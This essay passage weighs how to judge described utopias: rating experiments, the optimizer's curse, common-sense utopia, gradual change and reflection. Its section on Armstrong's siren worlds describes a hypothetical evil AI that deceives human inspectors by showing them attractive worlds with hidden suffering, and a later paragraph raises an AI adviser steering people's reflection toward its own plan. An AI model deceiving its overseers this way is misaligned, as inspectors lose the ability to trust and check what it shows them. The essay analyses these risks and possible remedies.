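| Omission | Little change | Little change | Rating moves, then settles | Decides the choice |
| Disagreement | Little change | Little change | Little change, while other readers stay firmly opposed | Decides the choice |
| Incompleteness | Steady for some worlds, erratic for others | Steady for some worlds, erratic for others | Some pairs remain impossible to rank | Often makes no difference |
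| Construction | Possibly little change | Rating moves | Rating still depends on the wording | Depends on how the question is put |

Having people rate the same description twice, in identical words, mainly measures how much their ratings vary without any rewording. If a typical reader's rating moves by half a point between sessions, a change of 0.3 after rewording is within normal variation, but a change of 1.5 would suggest that the wording affected the rating. Three months between sessions should be long enough for most people to forget their earlier answers, especially if they rated a dozen worlds.

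It is hard to reword a description of a utopia without changing what readers infer from it. "Members work four hours a day" and "members have twenty hours a day free of work" contain the same information, and so do "95 percent stay for life" and "5 percent leave", but a reader may wonder why the author mentioned leaving at all. After each rating, the researchers should therefore ask what the reader assumed, for example whether critics can publish a newspaper. They could then tell whether the new wording changed the reader's preference or their guess about what the society is like.

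The stages would be the best test of omission. One group could start with the most attractive facts and another with the least attractive, and both would eventually learn all of them. Suppose the groups begin with averages of 4.3 and 2.5. If they finish at 3.6 and 3.5, the early difference came from missing information. If they finish at 4.2 and 2.6, the order in which they learned the facts still affects how they see the same world. That would support the view that people construct their preferences, although first impressions can also persist in people who know what they want.

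When choosing between worlds, people need to be able to answer "equally good" or "I can't compare them" as well as name a favourite. They should also make each choice several times, as in Loomes and Pogrebna's experiments. Picking the same world nine times out of ten is good evidence of a preference. Someone who picks each world about half the time may be indifferent or may be unable to compare them, and the slight improvement would help to show which.

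Some of the choices should include the reader's own life as an option. Readers may prefer it just because it is familiar, so the researchers should also ask which world would be better for a stranger with no ties to either.

Finally, the researchers should publish results for each person, because an average could hide differences between readers. If 40 percent consistently liked the world, 30 percent consistently disliked it and the rest changed their answer with the wording, each hypothesis would be true of some readers.

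I suspect the results would depend more on the kind of question than on the kind of person. Most readers would probably prefer a world without hunger to the same world with it, whatever the wording. They would be less consistent about whether children should grow up in one home or in twenty, and least consistent when comparing two complete societies that are each better than ours in different ways. The low scores of described utopias are weak evidence that people have no stable preferences, because omission, suspicion and disagreement would be enough to produce those scores even if preferences were stable.

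Even the full experiment would test only the preferences people have as readers. The students in Hoeffler and Ariely's study could hear the annoying sounds they were choosing between, but nobody can try living in an invented society to find out whether they like it.

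## Should a world be accepted or rejected by how its description sounds?

Nobody can try living in an invented society, so anyone choosing among possible futures has to rely heavily on descriptions. They may reject a good world or accept a bad one because of how its description sounds.

Karnofsky worries about worlds that would be good but sound unappealing. When every description of a glorious future puts people off, they are tempted to give up on the long run and work only on nearer goals.

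Disliking the description of a world is weak evidence that the world is bad if nearly all worlds sound unappealing. Suppose that 90 percent of good worlds and 95 percent of bad ones sound unappealing when described. A reader who starts with a 50 percent chance that a world is good, and then dislikes its description, should lower that chance only to about 49 percent.

With the same numbers, an appealing description would be better evidence, raising the chance that the world was good from 50 to 67 percent. But that assumes nobody picked the world because it sounded appealing.

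### Armstrong's siren worlds

In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014), the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines a superintelligent AI that is secretly evil. Its makers let it only design future worlds and show them to human inspectors, along with a plan for bringing each world about. If the inspectors approve a world, the plan works exactly as promised. The AI can do harm only by choosing which worlds to show.

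Such an AI would design a siren world, one that inspectors find irresistible and that conceals as much suffering as possible. A future universe would be far more complicated than any inspection of it, so the AI would have plenty of places to hide the suffering. The victims would be where no inspector would think to look, unlike the child in the basement in Omelas, whom everyone in the city knows about.

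Armstrong thinks the siren world that would fool him would at first look "complicated, wrong and scary", with a hint of something more. The longer he studied it, the better he would think he understood his own values, and he would come to see every doubt as further confirmation. A reader who has accepted Yudkowsky's view that eutopia is scary, and learned to distrust comfortable utopias, could therefore fall for a disturbing one if its designer knew the reader's tastes.

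Armstrong then removes the evil AI from the scenario. If siren worlds are possible, a search through every possible world will find them even if nobody designed them. It will also find what he calls marketing worlds, where nobody has hidden anything on purpose but everything serves to impress the inspector.

He compares a population of independent, happy people with a population of puppets whose controller can make them appear to feel anything. The puppets will do better on almost any test of happiness that an outside observer can apply, because happy people have bad moods and don't announce their happiness for the benefit of observers.

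One reader objected that nobody has the computing power to search through whole universes. Armstrong replied that an AI might ask people to approve or reject the predicted results of its plan. People would then face the same difficulty in judging a single world.

### Picking the best-looking world

Choosing the option that looks best tends to favor overestimates, even when nobody is cheating. *Optimizer's curse*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a simple example. Three options are all worth zero, and someone estimates each with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1. No single estimate is biased, but the highest of the three will average about 0.85, so whoever picks that option will, on average, overestimate its value by that amount.

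Worlds also differ in how good they really are. Suppose their true values average 50, with a standard deviation of 10. Each world's apparent value is its true value plus an error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 10. An inspector looks at some number of worlds and picks the one with the highest apparent value.

One world in 10,000 is now a siren, which looks worth 150 but is really worth −100. The inspector chooses a siren whenever they come across one. The table gives average results.

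| Worlds inspected | Winner's apparent value, no sirens | Winner's true value, no sirens | Chance that a siren wins | Winner's true value, sirens included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72 | 61 | 0.1% | 61 |
| 100 | 85 | 68 | 1% | 66 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 73 | 9.5% | 56 |
| 1,000,000 | 119 | 84 | almost 100% | −100 |

Without sirens, the inspector is always too optimistic, and the error grows with the length of the search. The winner of a million worlds looks 35 points better than it is, but it is still much better than the winner of ten, so a longer search is worthwhile.

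When some worlds are sirens, the inspector does best by looking at about a hundred. Searching a thousand gives a worse result on average than searching ten, and searching a million almost certainly ends in disaster.

*Goodhart's Curse* describes this general problem, in which a search for the highest score on an imperfect measure favors options that the measure overrates. Yudkowsky named the problem partly after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

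Utopian writers try out few versions of a world before publishing one, so the fact that readers liked Bellamy's *Looking Backward* is some evidence in its favour. It would be much weaker evidence if a computer had tested a million versions of his imagined Boston on readers and kept the most popular one.

### Replies to Armstrong

Some readers thought Armstrong had shown only that the best-looking world is unlikely to be the best one, though it might still be very good. One reader argued that if people's judgement is their best guide, the world they judge best is still their best bet. *All I know is Goodhart* makes a similar point mathematically. If errors in either direction are equally likely, they cancel out, and it is still rational to choose whatever scores highest.

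That is true of the ordinary errors in the table, so Armstrong needs another reason to expect a bad result. He argues that looking good uses up resources. If the inspectors count only bananas, but people also want apples, the world with the most bananas will probably have no apples.

Another reader suggested how a world could seem better without being better. Among all possible worlds, those that seem better usually are. But among worlds that already seem excellent, real improvements are hard to find, while exploiting an inspector's biases stays about as easy as before. Further gains in appearance will therefore come increasingly from deception. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) similarly warns that strong optimisation in AI training can make a proxy measure negatively correlated with the developer's real aim.

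The most persistent critic argued that good things occur together. Places with few abortions also tend to have less poverty and fewer unwanted pregnancies, and a fast, efficient car has to be aerodynamic even if nobody asked for that. The critic said an AI would likewise have to do extra work to produce a world that was rich, free and educated but terrible in some other way. Armstrong answered that an AI asked only to minimise abortions might produce a world with no conceptions, or no people.

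The critic is probably right about societies fairly similar to ours, but the pattern can fail at the extremes. For example, tall people are usually heavier than short people, but the tallest person on record was not the heaviest. The pattern can therefore mislead an inspector who chooses from a huge range of worlds, because that inspector is choosing from the extremes.

Paul Christiano, the AI researcher whose proposal inspired the essay, replied that the proposal never involved searching for good worlds. He also asked why anyone would make the search more powerful than the process that judges its results. Avoiding this is a good rule for designing such a system, but people who judge plans from a superintelligent AI would already have broken it.

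Armstrong's remedy is to search less and settle for a world that is good enough. Suppose that one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is a siren or marketing world. Someone who looked at 10¹⁰¹ random worlds could expect to find about ten acceptable ones, with only a 1 in 10¹⁹ chance of finding a siren or marketing world. A reader suggested stopping at the first acceptable world, and Armstrong agreed that this was better.

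Settling for the first acceptable world depends on deceptive worlds being much rarer than good ones. One reader thought they might be common, because an AI that nearly shares human values could produce worlds that look right but aren't. If there were one such world for every good one, the first acceptable world would have an even chance of being deceptive. Armstrong accepted that this approach also gives no protection when a hostile designer decides which worlds people see.

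Another reader was horrified by the idea of handling a faulty goal by pursuing it less effectively, but admitted having no better fix. Armstrong later moved some way from his original position. When asked whether people should instead optimise carefully, taking full account of their uncertainty, he largely agreed, though he thought some restraint might still be useful.

### A utopia with nothing hidden

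A world can also go badly wrong without any deception. Moorhouse and MacAskill's "common-sense utopia" is an example. Its people are happy and can choose among many cultures, science keeps advancing, and animals suffer very little. It avoids most of the usual complaints about utopias, since nobody has to live in one particular way and there is still plenty to discover.

The description leaves open how people treat conscious digital beings. Owning them could be wrong even if they enjoyed their work. People might also delete them casually, although death may be bad for them. Giving them full rights could also be a mistake, because they could multiply so fast that they would soon outvote everyone else. That would be a disaster on any view that gives special importance to human values.

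The description also leaves open what makes a life go well. If only pleasant experience matters, a civilisation devoted to art and achievement may waste resources that could have supported far more pleasure. But if friendship and knowledge matter in themselves, a civilisation of blissful machines would lack nearly everything of value. Its inhabitants might never complain, because they could have engineered themselves to be satisfied with mediocre lives.

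Moorhouse and MacAskill's best evidence is that most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or cruel punishments, and that often even the victims didn't see that these were wrong. People in a happy future would probably still make such mistakes, although greater wealth and knowledge might help them notice more of them.

Their claim that such a future could lose most of its value depends on how they measure value. They give early extinction a value of 0 and the best future people could realistically achieve a value of 1. If common-sense utopia is worth 0.4, a gamble with a 60 percent chance of the best future and a 40 percent chance of extinction is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

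On some moral views, value rises in proportion to the resources that people put to good use, so a utopia confined to one solar system is worth almost nothing compared with one that fills billions of galaxies. Even a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, would then be better than common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that such views can seem fanatical. Many readers will take this result as a reason to reject the views rather than the utopia.

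One reader of the essay summary *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025) proposed that extra people add less and less value once there are already many. On this view, common-sense utopia could come close to the best possible future. MacAskill replied that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed a similar view, and that it has problems of its own. For example, it would probably make early extinction look desirable, because the worst futures would be much more bad than the best ones would be good.

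In the same discussion, Carl Shulman objected that if a good future requires getting many separate things right, as in the product model, then correcting one mistake achieves little. With five factors that average one half, perfecting one raises the expected value from about 3 percent of the maximum to about 6 percent. With a hundred factors, it remains practically zero. MacAskill accepted this for a hundred factors but not for five. Anyone checking a description for moral errors has a similar problem, since they can't know how many errors they haven't thought of.

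In *Better Futures Discussion Thread* (2026), Moorhouse himself warned against treating a future that is far from the best as empty. Even with only a hundred-thousandth of the best future's value, it could be wildly better than today's world, and all its joy and freedom would be real. So someone choosing only between common-sense utopia and the present should not refuse the utopia just because something better is possible. But they would have good reason to hesitate if accepting it prevented later generations from correcting its mistakes.

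### Changing one step at a time

Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* criticises MacAskill for ranking possible futures, and quotes Popper's remark that we can't anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow. MacAskill partly agrees. In his essay on viatopia for the research organisation Forethought, he writes that any utopia designed now would probably look abhorrent to our more enlightened descendants.

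Karnofsky thinks people shouldn't choose a finished utopia at all. He expects the world to improve slowly, through many individual decisions, and considers this much better than dreaming up utopias and arguing about them. He suggests that someone who had lived through the last 300 years one step at a time might feel fine about the result.

He imagines that deep calm might one day become easy to achieve. Many people would achieve it, and others would start to complain that life was losing what made it interesting. Some of them would then decide not to become any calmer. People could judge by looking at their calm neighbours instead of relying on a description of a world of perfectly calm people.

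Gradual change also limits the search that makes siren worlds dangerous. Armstrong suggests considering only the futures that could follow from 25 yes-or-no decisions, which gives about 33.5 million. That is probably too few to include a marketing world, as long as none of the decisions is whether to switch on an AI that tries to please the inspectors.

But some improvements don't work in small steps. Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right overnight in 1967, because moving a few cars at a time would have killed people. A society that accepts only changes that help immediately may get stuck with a good arrangement and never reach a better one.

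Moorhouse and MacAskill compare eutopia to a small island that a ship is trying to reach. A reader who put questions to Moorhouse thought people would probably miss the island anyway and should work on improving the ship. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* is more optimistic about small targets. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers aimed at flight. The Wright brothers had a clear aim, but they spent years testing gliders before they added an engine, so people can pursue a distant goal in steps.

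Gradual changes can be permanent, too. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that the first settlers of other star systems may claim nearly all the resources that people will ever have. Each launch could look like a small step, but later generations might be unable to undo it. Karnofsky's argument is much stronger for changes that people can reverse.

People may also change along the way. Suppose each generation gives up 2 percent of its privacy for some convenience and thinks the trade is worth it. After a hundred generations, people have only about 13 percent of the privacy the first generation had. The first generation might have been appalled, but the hundredth may see nothing wrong, because it has never known anything else.

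One of Armstrong's readers described a more extreme case, in which people replace their bodies, then parts of their minds, and finally merge until no individuals remain. They take every step voluntarily because they think the next stage is better, and the reader saw no reason to call the result bad. Another reader replied that we call this progress when it happens slowly, but when it happens quickly "we call it wireheading", meaning direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres. Consent at every step doesn't settle which reader is right, because the earlier steps produced the values that lead people to consent to the last one.

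### Trying a world and coming back

Clara, the reader who rated *Walden Two* 3 out of 5, could learn more from living there for a year than from any summary. She would find out whether she could keep her dog and whether anyone minded when she complained about the soup. If she hated it, she could leave, having lost a year. A trial would therefore reduce the harm from both rejecting a good world that sounds bad and accepting a bad one that sounds good, because she could test the first and leave the second.

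Karnofsky's waiting room with four doors depends on such a right of return, which people may choose to remember or forget. Someone who remembers the exit may never fully settle in, and Yudkowsky would say their challenges will feel less real. Someone who forgets it gets a more realistic trial but can't leave until the ten years are up, even if the first month is unbearable. Karnofsky's rules also stop people who remember from convincing those who have forgotten, which protects the choice to forget but removes a possible source of help.

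Someone who decides whether to stay in a world after living there for years has also had years to get used to it. Clara might come to love *Walden Two* because it is good for her, or just because she lives there. If the community trained its adults as thoroughly as *Brave New World* conditions its children, her wish to stay would not be evidence that it was good for her.

She could guard against this by listing in advance what would worry her, such as losing touch with her sister, and asking a friend in Leeds to read the list to her at the end. It would also help to compare her with someone who grew up in *Walden Two* and spent a year in Leeds. If each preferred the place they had known longest, habit would be a likely explanation, but if both preferred *Walden Two*, that would be much better evidence in its favour.

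A right to return is worth less if there is little to return to. After ten years Clara's job would be gone, her friends might have moved away, and she might have a child who had never lived anywhere else. Going back would be even harder for a whole society, especially if it had dismantled its old institutions or some of its members wanted to stay.

Trials also show only what happens to the person trying out the world. A visitor to common-sense utopia could have a marvellous decade without learning whether the software that cooked her dinner was conscious. A siren world would also pass the trial, because its suffering would happen somewhere she never went.

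### Judging after reflection

Careful thought can catch some errors that a pleasant visit would miss. A reader of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* suggested leaving these questions until after something like the philosopher Toby Ord's Long Reflection. People would first make themselves safe from catastrophe, then take as long as they needed to work out what they valued before doing anything permanent. The reader doubted that provisional answers would change what anyone should do now. MacAskill replied that the questions already matter, though he called the work exploratory.

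Delay would let people study digital minds before deciding whether anyone may own them. It would also let them hear objections from people who dislike a proposed world, and ask what its description leaves out. Delay seems the best of these methods for finding moral errors that make nobody unhappy.

Reflection may not produce agreement, however. MacAskill considers it less likely that humans would converge on one moral view while aliens and AIs reached different ones. He thinks that if the target is narrow, shared human preferences probably aren't enough to lead everyone to it. Something else would have to, such as much stronger arguments for the correct view, and that might also persuade other kinds of minds. Otherwise, people could still want different worlds after centuries of reflection.

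Reflection can also go wrong in the way Armstrong feared. In his siren world, he is won over because he is encouraged to think about goodness and then has his conclusions confirmed. People who reflect with the help of an AI would need a way to tell whether it was correcting their mistakes or leading them towards its own plan. They could compare several separately trained advisers, or keep some groups away from the AI's arguments, but an argument that persuades everyone could still be wrong.

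Moorhouse and MacAskill add that a society could fear moral error so much that it became overbearing or stifled the freedom it needed to improve. It could also preserve the values of the early twenty-first century and miss later progress, or let its values drift until they were worthless.

People already disagree about how much change to allow. Moorhouse contrasts those who think a great future must carry on recognisably human values with those who think it must be radically different, perhaps with different kinds of beings in charge. Someone who now wants a recognisably human future might reflect for a century and decide that it doesn't matter. Before starting, they would have to decide whether to trust that later judgement or treat it as a sign that the reflection had changed them too much.
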